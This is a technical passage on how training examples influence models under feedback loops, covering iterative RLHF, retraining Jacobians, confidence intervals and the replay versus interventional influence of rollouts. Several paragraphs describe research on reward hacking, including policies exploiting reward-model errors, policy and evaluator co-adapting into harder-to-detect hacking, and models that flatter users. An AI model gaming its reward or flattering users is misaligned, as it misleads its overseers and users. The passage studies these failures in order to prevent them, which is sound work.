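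The argument is informal, and a KL penalty weakens it. At the exact tabular optimum, the odds between two responses depend on e^(r/κ), where r is the difference in their rewards and κ is the penalty's coefficient. This varies smoothly with r, so the map can have a finite sensitivity, but it is very large when κ = 0.0001. If two responses are equally likely at first, raising one's reward by 0.001 raises its probability from 50% to 99.995%. The conclusion still holds in practice for small penalties. The theorem would also require a strongly convex loss, which neural reward models don't have.

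Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, look at the same loop from the policy's side. Let φ be the parameters of the reward model after retraining on the policy's responses. They show that

dφ/dθ = E[I(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y | x)ᵀ],

where I(x, y) is the influence of the response y on φ. A response thus moves the reward model to the extent that it is influential and the policy can make it more likely. Multiplying by the effect of φ on the average reward gives the term E[∇R_θ] that ordinary training leaves out.

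Gauthier and colleagues argue that adding this term back makes the policy less likely to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the labels are accurate, retraining lowers the rewards of overrated responses, so the term makes the policy less likely to produce them. But if people overrate a response even more than the reward model does, the term makes the policy more likely to produce it.

They tested approximations of the term on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, over 500 iterations. Another model compared the results with those of standard training on 817 questions. The better version won 440 comparisons and lost 256, but unlike standard training, it used the source of the preference labels to help choose which responses to train on. A version without this advantage showed a small improvement in this small experiment, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

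In Gauthier and colleagues' simpler simulations, standard training was most likely to go wrong when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted. This fits with Wolf and colleagues' results, in which larger reward models consistently did better.

Retraining between rounds may also be too slow. *CoRe* (2026) reports that within a few hundred updates, a video generator left the range where a fixed reward model was reliable. It proposes a reward model that changes along with the generator. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read rollouts during training and write new penalties for bad behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined.

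A faster grader doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other until they converge on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. Such a pair could be stable, because retraining either one would change nothing.

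## How does feedback change the influence of a training example?

In the coin example, the influence function estimated that one flip out of 1,000 raised the fitted θ by 0.0003, with the other flips held fixed. But when the forecaster deploys the slightly higher θ, the coin's chances shift slightly and the next 1,000 flips come from a different distribution, so one flip can affect later models that never train on it.

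### How the effect reaches later models

Suppose a developer fits each new model only to data from the last deployment. Extra weight w on an example z in the first batch moves the next model, θ₁, by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ₁)/n per unit of weight, as before. The effect of this shift on the following refit depends on the *Jacobian* of the retraining map G, written ∇G, which contains the derivative of each new parameter with respect to each old one.

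A shorter 2025 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* derived this Jacobian. The derivation starts from the fact that a refit has a zero average gradient on its own training data:

E[∇ℓ(z; G(θ))] = 0, with z drawn from D(θ).

A change in θ affects the left-hand side in two ways, and the two effects have to cancel. It changes the refit G(θ), which contributes H∇G(θ). It also changes the data, and by the same step as in the policy gradient this contributes

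F = E[∇ℓ(z; G(θ)) ∇log p_θ(z)ᵀ].

Setting the sum to zero gives

∇G(θ) = −H⁻¹F.

The matrix F measures how much the average training gradient changes when the developer deploys a slightly different model. It resembles the shift term from the section on performative optima, but it multiplies the score function by the gradient of the loss instead of the loss itself. If the data don't respond to the model, F is zero.

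The paper uses this Jacobian to calculate confidence intervals. The influence of a single example follows from it by the chain rule, because each later round multiplies the shift by the Jacobian once more. After k further rounds, the change in the model per unit of weight is

−∇G(θₖ) ⋯ ∇G(θ₁) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ₁)/n.

For the coin, G(θ) = μ + εθ, so the Jacobian is ε. The general formula gives the same value. At the stable point with X = 1, the gradient is −0.5 for heads and 1.5 for tails, and the scores are 0.267 and −0.8. Multiplying each gradient by its score and weighting by the probabilities of heads and tails gives F = 0.75 × (−0.5) × 0.267 − 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. Since H = 2, the Jacobian is −F/H = 0.2, which equals ε.

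The flip that raised θ₁ by 0.0003 therefore raises θ₂ by 0.00006, θ₃ by 0.000012 and θ₄ by 0.0000024. By the contraction theorem, the Jacobian can multiply the size of a shift by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is below 1, the effect of a one-off example always fades.

These are average effects, because a slightly higher θ only makes some outcomes slightly more likely. If the forecaster instead refitted to the later flips exactly as recorded, the earlier flip would affect only θ₁.

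### Gradient steps

With repeated gradient descent, an example also affects later models through the parameters themselves, because each step starts from the current model instead of fitting a new one. An example in a batch of n moves the next model by −η∇ℓ/n. The expanded 2026 version of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* shows that each later step then multiplies a small shift by

I − η(H + F),

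where I is the identity matrix. On a fixed distribution this would be I − ηH.

In the coin example, H + F = 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. With η = 0.1, each step keeps 84% of a shift, compared with 80% if the forecast did not affect the coin. After ten steps, 17% of the shift remains instead of 11%. Feedback makes a training example's influence fade more slowly here, whereas under full retraining an example has a later effect only because of feedback.

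### Sources that contribute in every round

If a single clerical error causes a bank to record a few repaid loans as defaults, the effect on the model fades as described above. But when one branch makes the same error every quarter, the effects add up, because each new batch pushes the model in the same direction while the effects of earlier batches are still present.

To calculate the total, suppose every round gives a small extra weight w to examples like z, now measured as a share of the whole batch. The new stable model satisfies

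E[∇ℓ(z′; θ)] + w∇ℓ(z; θ) = 0, with z′ drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes the first term through both the loss and the data, at a combined rate of H + F. Differentiating at w = 0 therefore gives

dθ_PS/dw = −(H + F)⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ_PS).

The fixed-data formula has only H in place of H + F. The two are related by

(H + F)⁻¹ = (I − ∇G)⁻¹H⁻¹ = (I + ∇G + ∇G² + …)H⁻¹,

where the last step requires that retraining converges. The persistent influence is thus the sum of the direct effect of the latest batch, the remaining effect of the batch before it, and so on.

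A lemma in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, 2022) generalizes this result. The paper multiplies the probability of each data point by 1 + u·g(z) under every deployed model, where g averages zero and u is small. It proves that, as u increases from zero, the stable model moves at a rate of −(H + F)⁻¹E[∇ℓ g]. If g raises only the share of examples very similar to z, this reduces to the formula above. The lemma requires εβ < γ, bounded data and a distribution map that changes smoothly, so it doesn't cover an institution that acts on a cutoff.

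For the coin, the sum is 1 + ε + ε² + … = 1/(1 − ε), or 1.25 at ε = 0.2. Suppose every batch of 1,000 flips comes with one extra flip that has X = 1 and landed heads. The fixed-data formula gives a shift of 0.00025 at the stable point, and the corrected formula gives 0.0003125. Solving directly for the new stable point gives a shift of 0.000312. The fixed-data formula therefore underestimates the influence of the extra flips by a fifth.

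### Influence on other parameters

With more than one parameter, feedback can also change which parameters an example affects. Cutler and colleagues illustrate their results with a two-parameter model that predicts the mean of a two-part data point. The feedback crosses over: the first parameter shifts the second part of the data, and the second parameter shifts the first, each at a rate ρ. Then H is the identity matrix, and

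(H + F)⁻¹ = 1/(1 − ρ²) × [1, ρ; ρ, 1],

with a semicolon between the rows.

Suppose ρ = 0.9, and a persistent source pushes only the first parameter, by 0.01 per refit. By this formula, the first parameter ends up 0.053 higher and the second 0.047 higher. The second parameter rises only because other data respond to the first. An influence estimate based on H alone would put the source's effect on the second parameter at zero.

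The effect of feedback also depends on the direction in which a source pushes the parameters. If a source pushes both parameters up equally, feedback multiplies its influence by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it pushes one up and the other down, feedback counteracts the push and multiplies its influence by 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53. Two sources with equal influence on fixed data can therefore differ in influence by a factor of 19 at the stable point.

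### As feedback nears the threshold

In the original coin example, Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be below 1/2 − μ, so that no allowed forecast implies a probability above 1. With μ = 0.2, ε must be below 0.3, which keeps the multiplier 1/(1 − ε) below about 1.43. A smaller μ allows stronger feedback. If μ = 0.01 and θ stays between −1/2 and 1/2, ε can be as high as 0.98, which makes the multiplier 50.

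Near the threshold, the full effect of a persistent source takes many refits to appear. At ε = 0.2, two refits produce 96% of it. At ε = 0.9, the first refit produces only 10%, and reaching 90% takes 22 refits. When ε is this high, a developer who removed a source and checked only the next model would greatly underestimate the source's full effect.

Small errors in the estimated feedback also matter more when feedback is strong. Overestimating ε by 0.03 changes the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.30 if the true value is 0.2, but from 10 to 14.3 if it is 0.9. Strong feedback also limits the first-order formula to smaller changes. If the source adds one extra flip for every ten, the true shift without feedback is 91% of the first-order estimate, but when ε = 0.9 it is only half.

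The same calculation applies to a generative model that takes a share λ of its training data from its own outputs. In the example of a number generator with a learned mean, a fraction λ of a one-off shift remains after each round, and the final effect of a persistent source is 1/(1 − λ) times its effect in one round. When λ = 1, a one-off shift never fades, and a persistent source keeps moving the model without limit. The formula for persistent influence does not apply in this case because H + F is zero and has no inverse.

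In expert iteration, how long an example's influence lasts can depend on which aspect of the model's behaviour we measure. For instance, if one unusual batch changes the ratio of two correct answers from 5:1 to 6:1, exact retraining keeps it at 6:1 from then on.

### Negative feedback

Some predictions make themselves less accurate, as when a warning prevents the event it predicts. Sensitivity ε can't be negative, so a signed coefficient c describes this feedback, with G(θ) = μ + cθ. If c = −0.5, a one-off shift of 0.01 becomes −0.005, then 0.0025, then −0.00125 with each retraining. A persistent source has 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of the influence it would have if the data were fixed, because the data partly counteract it.

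The formula for a persistent source can give an answer even when retraining doesn't converge. With c = −2, it gives a third of the fixed-data influence. But full retraining doubles any shift and reverses its sign every round, so the developer would never reach the stable model that the formula describes. Small gradient steps do reach it. Here H + F = 6, so each step with η = 0.1 reduces any shift to 40% of its previous size.

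### From influence to uncertainty

A fitted model differs from the model that unlimited data would give because its sample happened to contain some examples and not others. To first order, this sampling error is the sum of the influences of all the examples in the sample. If influence carries over to later rounds, sampling error does too.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) turns this into a central limit theorem for retraining. For a fixed number of rounds t and a large sample of n examples in each, the error of the latest model is approximately normal, with covariance Vₜ/n. The 2026 version writes Vₜ as a recursion:

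Vₜ₊₁ = ∇G Vₜ ∇Gᵀ + Σₜ₊₁.

Σₜ₊₁ is the usual covariance from the latest sample. The other term is the error inherited from earlier rounds, which the Jacobian multiplies on both sides because a covariance is a squared quantity. Developers omit this inherited error if they treat the deployed model as given and calculate ordinary error bars from the latest batch. For gradient steps, I − η(H + F) replaces ∇G, and the covariance of a single step replaces Σₜ₊₁.

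In the coin example, the variance approaches 1/(1 − ε²) times its usual value. At ε = 0.2, this makes a confidence interval only 2% wider, but a persistent source has 25% more influence. At ε = 0.9, the interval is 2.3 times as wide and the influence is 10 times as large. The influence grows more because a persistent source shifts the estimate in the same direction each time, while random errors have different signs in different rounds and partly cancel. A confidence interval of nearly the usual width is therefore not evidence that feedback has little effect on influence.

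Cutler and colleagues study a different procedure, in which the developer takes one gradient step per observation, deploys after each step and averages all the models at the end. For a large number of steps T, each observation moves this average by about −(H + F)⁻¹∇ℓ/T. This is the same formula as for a persistent source, even though each observation appears only once, because the observation affects every later model and averaging adds these effects together. In the coin example, feedback makes the standard error of the average 1.25 times as large.

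They also prove that this average is asymptotically the best estimate of the stable model, in the sense that no other method, including those that try to learn how the data respond to the model, has a lower worst-case error over small changes to the problem. To do better, a developer needs stronger assumptions, such as a known form for the response.

That theorem requires a very large number of deployments and gives no procedure for estimating the covariance from data. The results for a fixed number of rounds suit a developer who can deploy only a few times, but they require an estimate of ∇G.

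### Estimating the Jacobian

A developer can estimate H and the gradients from the latest batch, but F also contains the score function ∇log p_θ(z), which the developer doesn't know. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) estimates it by deploying slightly different models. In addition to the current θ, the developer deploys one variant for each parameter, with only that parameter raised by a small amount h. A lender might do this by using slightly different rules in different regions.

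The developer then fits a function s(z, θ) to the score by minimising the average of ‖∇log p_θ(z) − s(z, θ)‖². Expanding the square gives a term that doesn't involve s, a term one can calculate, and a cross term that contains the unknown score. The cross term equals

Σⱼ (∂/∂θⱼ E[sⱼ(z, θ)] − E[∂sⱼ(z, θ)/∂θⱼ]),

where the sum runs over the parameters. The derivative outside the average is the only part that requires other deployments, and the developer estimates it by dividing the difference between two averages by h.

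The choice of h trades off noise against nonlinearity, as in performative gradient descent. With m samples from each deployment, the paper's bound on the squared error of the Jacobian contains the terms h and 1/(h√m), which are equal when h = m^(−1/4). This gives h = 0.1 for 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. The bound then shrinks only as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. The method also needs one extra deployment per parameter in every round, which limits it to small models.

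### The lender, school and routing experiments

The 2026 paper tested its intervals in three settings, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. In the earlier version's simulation, ε was about 0.02, so inherited error could hardly have affected the results.

The lender is entirely simulated. When the model predicts higher risk, interest rates rise and safer borrowers leave, so the remaining borrowers are riskier. With weak feedback, the mix of borrowers changes gradually with the model's single parameter, θ, while strong feedback makes it change abruptly but continuously around θ = 0.05. The lender collects 2,000 records per round with weak feedback and 10,000 with strong feedback.

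The school setting uses data on a programme that encourages students to see ability as something they can develop. A model with four parameters predicts which students will reach a certain level of achievement, and students with low predictions are more likely to get the programme. A small neural network trained on the real data simulates the students' outcomes. Where the programme helps, feedback is negative, because a higher prediction makes a student less likely to get the programme and so less likely to succeed.

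The routing setting uses the fast-or-slow router from the section on reinforcement learning. The frozen language model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the 19,254 questions come from GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, the slow mode takes a vote among five direct answers. The router picks a mode five times per question, and each pick draws a stored response. The response's utility is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens.

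Each training label has a weight proportional to the difference in utility between the best fast response and the best slow one. If all five picks use the same mode, the weight is zero, so the current router determines which comparisons its successor learns from. The score function is proportional to the number of slow picks minus the expected number. Because this function is known exactly, the experiment needs no perturbed deployments.

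The table shows how often the intervals under full retraining contained the *exact model* and how often they contained the stable model. The exact model is the one that retraining on unlimited data would have produced by that round. For the stable model, the researchers widened the intervals by a bound on the remaining distance to it, except in the last column, where the developer fits once and ignores feedback.

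| Experiment | Exact model, with inherited error | Exact model, without it | Stable model, with inherited error | Stable model, without it | Stable model, single fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, weak feedback | 94.78% | 94.78% | 95.24% | 95.23% | 81.98% |
| Lender, strong feedback | 94.67% | 88.77% | 96.60% | 92.11% | 4.43% |
| School | 95.05% | 94.82% | 96.58% | 96.42% | 80.35% |
| Routing | 94.74% | 94.71% | 98.61% | 98.60% | 84.86% |

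Ignoring inherited error lowered coverage by about 6 percentage points for the exact model under strong feedback, and by at most about 0.2 points elsewhere. Stopping after a single fit was much worse in every setting, because that fit estimates the best model for the initial data rather than the stable model. Repeated gradient descent also did well when inherited error was included, with coverage of the exact model between 94.8% and 95.0%.

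The recursion roughly predicts the loss of coverage under strong feedback. The Jacobian in that case was about 0.57, so the true variance should approach 1/(1 − 0.57²), or about 1.5, times the variance estimated from the latest batch. An interval that omits this increase should contain the exact model about 89% of the time, close to the observed 88.77%.

For gradient descent, setting the score to zero reduced coverage further, to 84%. This fits the formula for gradient steps. With η = 0.5 and H about 1.1, a developer who ignores feedback assumes each step keeps about 45% of an earlier error, but it actually keeps about 76%.

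The strong-feedback test gave the estimator an advantage, because the exact score function was among those it could fit. The test also used 100,000 extra observations from each of the current and perturbed deployments in every round. When the researchers replaced the exact function with a polynomial that couldn't match the true score, the retraining intervals contained the exact model 93.2% of the time, so a rough estimate of the feedback still recovered most of the lost coverage.

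### How large was the feedback?

The paper also compares the measured size of the Jacobian near the stable model with the contraction factor that could be proved in advance. The formula for persistent sources shows that the measured size limits how much feedback can change their influence.

| Experiment | Proven contraction factor | Measured size of ∇G | Implied effect on persistent influence |
|---|---|---|---|
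| Lender, weak feedback | 0.18 | 0.008 | changes it by less than 1% |
| Lender, strong feedback | 0.63 | 0.57 | multiplies it by about 2.3 |
| School | 0.76 | 0.13 | changes it by at most about 15% |
| Routing | 0.85 | 0.07 | changes it by at most about 7% |

The proven factors can be much larger than the measured ones. In the routing experiment, the researchers waited 55 rounds to be sure that the model was within 0.001 of the stable model. If the measured factor held everywhere, four rounds would have been enough. Under a proven factor of 0.85, feedback could also multiply a persistent source's influence by up to 6.8, but the measured Jacobian shows that the fixed-data formula is nearly right in this case.

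The routing result is weak evidence about language models that train on their own text. The router has only five parameters, and the penalty on them keeps the curvature H at 1 or more in every direction. This limits how far a change in the data can move the next refit. The language model never changes, so the router affects only how often each kind of response appears. When a language model's weights change, the loss may have little or no curvature in some directions, and the effect of an example may fade slowly or not at all in those directions.

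## Can a rollout's full influence be recovered from training logs?

The formulas for influence under feedback average over everything that could happen after a training example. But a developer who wants to know why a model flatters its users usually has only the log of a single run: the prompts, the sampled responses, their rewards and perhaps saved copies of the parameters. Rege, whose paper introduced the two-round slot-machine example, studies what such a log can reveal about one rollout's influence.

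### Two counterfactuals for one rollout

Suppose a run has T rounds with one rollout each, and we want the influence of the rollout in round t. Let w be the weight on its update. The actual run has w = 1. With w = 0, the model still produces the rollout but learns nothing from it. Let h be the recorded history up to and including this rollout, and let f be a possible continuation, the data from rounds t + 1 to T. Training on h and f with weight w gives a final model θ_w(h, f). Let B(θ) be a measure of the behaviour of interest, such as the share of test questions on which the model flatters the user.

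*Replay influence* holds the continuation fixed:

I_rep(h, f) = dB(θ_w(h, f))/dw at w = 1.

A developer who has the training log and knows the update rule can calculate how one rollout affected the model, holding the other rollouts fixed, by repeating the training with a slightly different weight on that rollout.

*Interventional influence* lets the altered model generate its own later rollouts. If Q_w(f | h) is the probability that the continuation f follows h, then

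I_int(h) = d/dw Σ Q_w(f | h) B(θ_w(h, f)) at w = 1,

where the sum runs over all possible continuations.

Both definitions can consistently hold h fixed because the model learns from a rollout only after producing it, so changing w can't alter anything in h. If we also fixed what came after h, intervention would be the same as replay. If we fixed less than h, we would be averaging over other rollouts the model might have produced in round t, and would no longer be measuring the influence of the one in the log. The same response can have a different influence in a different round because it updates a different model.

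### The term that replay leaves out

The weight w appears twice in the definition of interventional influence, so the product rule gives two terms. Rege proves that

I_int(h) = E[I_rep(h, f)] + Σ Q′(f | h) B(θ(h, f)),

where E averages over the continuations of the original run, Q′ is the derivative of Q_w at w = 1, and θ(h, f) is the final model at w = 1. We can call the sum on the right the *future-data term*. It measures how the final behaviour changes because some continuations become likelier and others less likely.

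Probabilities add up to 1, so their changes add up to zero, and the future-data term is the covariance between the final behaviour B and the score d log Q_w/dw. It is zero if the reweighting doesn't change which data come later, or if every continuation leads to the same behaviour. It is large when the reweighting makes continuations more likely that end in very different behaviour from the rest.

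With a fixed source of data, only expected replay remains. Even then, interventional influence is an average over the batches that might have followed, so it may differ from the replay influence on the recorded batches. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive the same split for PPO and call the two parts the optimisation effect and the sampling effect. These effects correspond to the matrices H and F in the formula for gradient steps under feedback.

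### A reward whose influence changes sign

Rege proves that expected replay can be negative when the interventional influence is positive. Suppose a learner has two slot machines. The left one always pays, and the right one pays 90% of the time. The learner plays the left machine with probability p. A payoff from the left machine raises the log-odds of playing it, ln(p/(1 − p)), by ηw/p, and a payoff from the right machine lowers them by ηw/(1 − p). Dividing by the probability of the choice compensates for how rarely the learner plays some machines. If the machine doesn't pay, the policy stays the same.

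The learner starts with p = 0.25, or log-odds of −ln 3 (−1.099), plays the left machine and wins. The learning rate in this round is (ln 3)/4, so the update adds w ln 3 to the log-odds, where w is the weight. With w = 1, the log-odds rise to 0 and p rises to 0.5. Near w = 1, p increases at a rate of 0.275 per unit of weight.

In the second round, the learning rate is 1.5. The behaviour we measure is the final value of p.

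| Second round | Probability | Final p | Replay influence of the first win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays left, wins | 0.50 | 0.953 | −0.025 |
| Plays right, wins | 0.45 | 0.047 | −0.025 |
| Plays right, wins nothing | 0.05 | 0.500 | +0.275 |

The negative entries come from dividing by the probability. Suppose a slightly larger first update had left p at 0.55 instead of 0.5. A win on the left machine would then have added 1.5/0.55 = 2.73 to the log-odds instead of 3, and the final p would have been 0.949 instead of 0.953. A win on the right machine would have subtracted 3.33 instead of 3, for a final p of 0.042 instead of 0.047. In both cases, raising p after the first update lowers the final p. Expected replay, averaged over the table, is 0.95 × (−0.0248) + 0.05 × 0.275 = −0.010. By this measure, the first win made the learner slightly less likely to choose the better machine.

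But a higher p also makes the learner more likely to play left in the second round. The final p is 0.953 after playing left and averages 0.093 after playing right, a difference of 0.860. The future-data term is therefore 0.275 × 0.860 = 0.236, and the interventional influence is 0.236 − 0.010 = 0.226.

The signs also differ if we remove the first update completely. With the update, the average final p is 0.523. Replaying the original second round without the update raises the average slightly, to 0.528. If the learner instead plays a new second round without the update, it chooses the left machine only a quarter of the time, and the average falls to 0.296.

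Suppose we raise p by 0.001 before the second round and keep the same random draws. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the learner plays the same machine as before, and replay gives exactly the right change. In the remaining run, the learner switches from right to left, and its final p jumps by 0.86 on average. The future-data term comes entirely from these rare, large changes.

In the main text, Rege instead attributes the reversal to replay missing a correction, in which a zero reward from the worse machine steers the learner towards the better one. However, the paper's update rule multiplies every change by the reward, so a zero reward doesn't move the learner, whatever the rollout's weight, and both influences would be zero. The paper's proof uses a win on the better machine, as here. It requires a learning rate above 1 in the second round and a worse machine that pays almost as often as the better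 one. At a learning rate of 1.5, the right machine has to pay more than 83% of the time. At 0.01, expected replay would be positive and within 1% of the interventional influence.

### Why perfect replay is not enough

More replay doesn't always make up for the missing term. Rege proves that the interventional influence can remain undetermined even if the developer knows the original probability of every possible continuation and can replay each one with any weight on the rollout in question.

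The proof uses a learner whose state after the first round is θ = w − 1, which is 0 in the actual run. In the second round, the environment produces a 1 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−sθ))

and a 0 otherwise, where s is a property of the environment. The learner then sets its final state equal to this outcome, and the final state is also the behaviour we measure.

In the actual run θ = 0, so both outcomes have probability one half, whatever s is. Replaying either outcome gives a final state equal to that outcome, whatever w is, so replay influence is always zero. All the replay information is therefore the same for every s, but the interventional influence is s/4, which is 1 in an environment with s = 4 and −1 in an environment with s = −4.

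Replay shows what the altered learner would do with any given data, but not how the environment's probabilities depend on the learner, and s appears only in that dependence.

### When policy ratios supply the missing term

For some systems the developer already knows this dependence. Suppose each round consists of a context x, an action a and a reward r, with probability

D(x | past) · π_θ(a | x) · P(r | x, a, past).

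The learner's parameters θ appear only in the middle factor, the policy, which the developer can calculate. Rege calls such systems *action-only*. If we divide the probability of a continuation under the altered learner by its probability under the original one, D and P cancel and leave a product of policy ratios:

Λ_w(f) = the product over later rounds of π_altered(a | x)/π_original(a | x).

The average behaviour under the altered learner is then

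E[Λ_w(f) B(θ_w(h, f))],

where the average is over continuations of the *original* run. The developer needs to know the update rule, to work out what the altered policy would have been in each round, and must be able to evaluate B for the resulting models. The original learner must also have had some chance of producing every continuation that the altered one could produce.

We can check this on the slot machines with w = 0. The altered learner enters the second round with p = 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5 for playing left and 1.5 for playing right. Replaying the three outcomes in the table without the first update gives a final p of 0.993, 0.043 and 0.25. The weighted average is

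0.50 × 0.5 × 0.993 + 0.45 × 1.5 × 0.043 + 0.05 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.296,

the same as if the learner had played the second round afresh.

The underlying idea is older than language models. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) shows how to test a learning algorithm without bias on records of another system's randomised choices, though this requires more data. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) applied reweighting to advertising on the search engine Bing. They explain that the method has limits there because changing which advertisements appear affects how advertisers bid later. Advertisers are also hard to split into separate test groups, since they compete in the same auctions.

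If D or P depends on the learner in an unknown way, the influence is no longer identifiable, even from unlimited logs of the original system. The example with the unknown s also proves this if we treat the second-round outcome as a reward, because every value of s produces the same distribution of logs but a different influence. The developer then has to learn this dependence another way, such as by deploying slightly different models. Bottou and colleagues instead assume that advertisers have settled into an equilibrium and estimate how a small change would shift it.

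### Which language-model runs qualify?

Reinforcement learning with fixed prompts and a fixed grader fits the action-only form, because the policy is the only factor in a rollout's probability that depends on θ. For instance, Liu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, using an existing collection of prompts and a fixed classifier as the grader.

The condition still allows D and P to depend on anything in the recorded past. For example, suppose the developer retrains a reward model on logged responses and people's ratings of them. For any given continuation, the altered run would have trained the reward model on the same records, so the rewards would be the same and the ratios would still be correct. The ratios also remain correct if a rule drops prompts the model has mastered, as long as the rule uses only the success rates in the log.

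The condition fails when the response comes through a channel the log doesn't cover. If users also talk to each new version of a chatbot elsewhere and change how they write their prompts, D depends on the parameters and not just on the recorded past. A reward calculated from the policy's own probabilities also breaks the cancellation, but the developer knows the formula and could recompute the rewards for the altered policy.

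Even with fixed prompts and a fixed grader, the developer knows the action probabilities only approximately. Most systems generate text with one program and calculate gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that numerical differences between these programs make them assign different probabilities to the same token, even with the same parameters. Much of this error should cancel if the same program calculates both the numerator and the denominator of each probability ratio.

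Top-p sampling causes a more basic problem. It draws only from the most likely tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches a limit such as 95%. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability the software reports can then differ from the one it used to draw the token. Reweighting the original rollouts also requires that the original model could have produced every continuation the altered model could, and top-p sampling can violate this. A token just outside the limit has zero probability, but a slight change in the model can bring it inside. The original rollouts include no continuations that start with that token, so reweighting them can't account for those continuations.

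### One log contains one future

Using the theorem to recover the influence requires the distribution of continuations after h, but a log contains only one continuation. Records of other runs don't help much, because no other run will have the same history h, and averaging over different histories gives a different quantity. To see more continuations of h, the developer has to restore the model from just after round t and rerun the rest of the training. It would then be simpler to change w directly than to use the ratios.

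The product of the ratios also becomes very noisy over many rollouts. Suppose reweighting one rollout changes the probability of each later rollout by 1%, up or down with equal chance. Each ratio is then 1.01 or 0.99. The product of n such ratios averages 1, but its variance is 1.0001ⁿ − 1.

| Later rollouts | Variance of the product |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | about 22,000 |

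DeepSeek's run had about 5.3 million rollouts. Even if each ratio differed from 1 by only 0.1%, the product of that many ratios would have a variance of about 200, and estimating its average to within 10% would take about 20,000 complete runs.

The same problem occurs within a single response, because its probability is a product over tokens. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the length of the response. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain that correcting each token separately has less variance but is biased, while correcting the whole sequence is exact but very noisy. They reduce the variance without adding bias by using, for each token, only the ratios up to that token. However, their method corrects updates on one response, and an influence estimate would have to cover every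 response in the rest of the run.

For a very small change in w, we can avoid multiplying the ratios, because the derivative of their product at w = 1 is a sum of scores, one per later rollout. The variance of this sum grows only in proportion to n. But one run still gives a poor estimate of the covariance between the final behaviour and the summed score. If their correlation is 0.05, it takes roughly 1,600 continuations to reduce the standard error to half the future-data term, whatever that term's size. Liu and colleagues report that removing a single record often changes the final policy too little to be distinguished from the randomness between runs.

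Because of this randomness, the question can be about one specific trained model or about the range of models that training could produce. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that most attribution methods for fixed datasets predict how a model retrained from scratch would behave on average, not how a specific trained model would have turned out. *MAGIC* predicts the latter by holding the randomness of training fixed, so that only the data weights vary. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead ask how the data change the distribution of outcomes over training runs.

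The choice between these approaches matters more in reinforcement learning. If we hold every random draw fixed and change w by a tiny amount, the model almost always samples the same tokens, as the learner did in 999 of the 1,000 slot-machine runs. Replay influence is then the correct influence for that specific model. Interventional influence measures the effect on the average over runs, which can be large even when replay influence is exactly right for nearly every run.

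### Letting the future respond for a limited time

Many practical methods include a rollout's effect on later data generation for only a few rounds, which Rege formalizes as *depth-L truncation*. For L rounds after the reweighted rollout, the altered learner generates the data. After that, the data come from the distribution the original learner would have produced given the same history, but the altered learner keeps training on them until the end of the run. Setting L = 0 gives expected replay, and L = T − t gives the full interventional influence.

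The future-data term is a sum of contributions from each later round, and truncation leaves out the contributions after round t + L. Rege bounds each one by multiplying four quantities. Let b be the most that the reweighting can move the parameters in round t, and let ρ be the most by which each later update can multiply such a shift. Let v be the most that the probabilities of a round's data can change per unit of parameter change, and let Δ be the range of expected final behaviour across the possible data in that round. If these are the same in every round, the truncation error is at most

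b v Δ (ρᴸ + ρᴸ⁺¹ + … + ρᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹).

If ρ = 0.99, this bound falls to 1% of its full value at a depth of about 460 rounds, however long the run is. If ρ = 1, every round counts equally, so with 10,000 rounds remaining the developer would have to include 9,900 of them to reach the same 1%. If ρ = 1.001, the last round counts about 22,000 times as much as the first, so no short window keeps the bound small.

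For a gradient step, ρ is at least 1 if the loss is flat in some direction, as it often is for neural networks, and above 1 if the loss curves downwards in any direction. The bound can be too pessimistic late in a run, because the few remaining updates make Δ smaller. Still, before relying on a small L, a developer needs some evidence that shifts fade. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) attributes a model's behaviour to its most recent batch of training data, which Rege interprets as an approximation of this kind with a small L.

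### Do small steps make replay accurate?

Language-model training uses small learning rates, which helps. For the two slot machines, suppose every choice keeps a probability of at least p_min and no learning rate exceeds p_min/(1 − p_min). If B changes by at most K per unit of p, Rege proves that interventional influence and expected replay differ by at most

K(T − t)/(16 p_min³) · η_t · (η_{t+1} + … + η_T).

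With a constant learning rate η, this is proportional to η². Influence is usually proportional to η, so replay is accurate over a fixed number of rounds if the learning rate is small enough.

However, the bound also grows with the square of the number of later rounds. With η = 0.001, p_min = 0.1 and the final p as the behaviour (so K = 1), replay influence is at most η/(4p_min) = 0.0025. With seven later rounds, the bound on the gap is 0.0031, so it no longer guarantees even that replay influence has the right sign.

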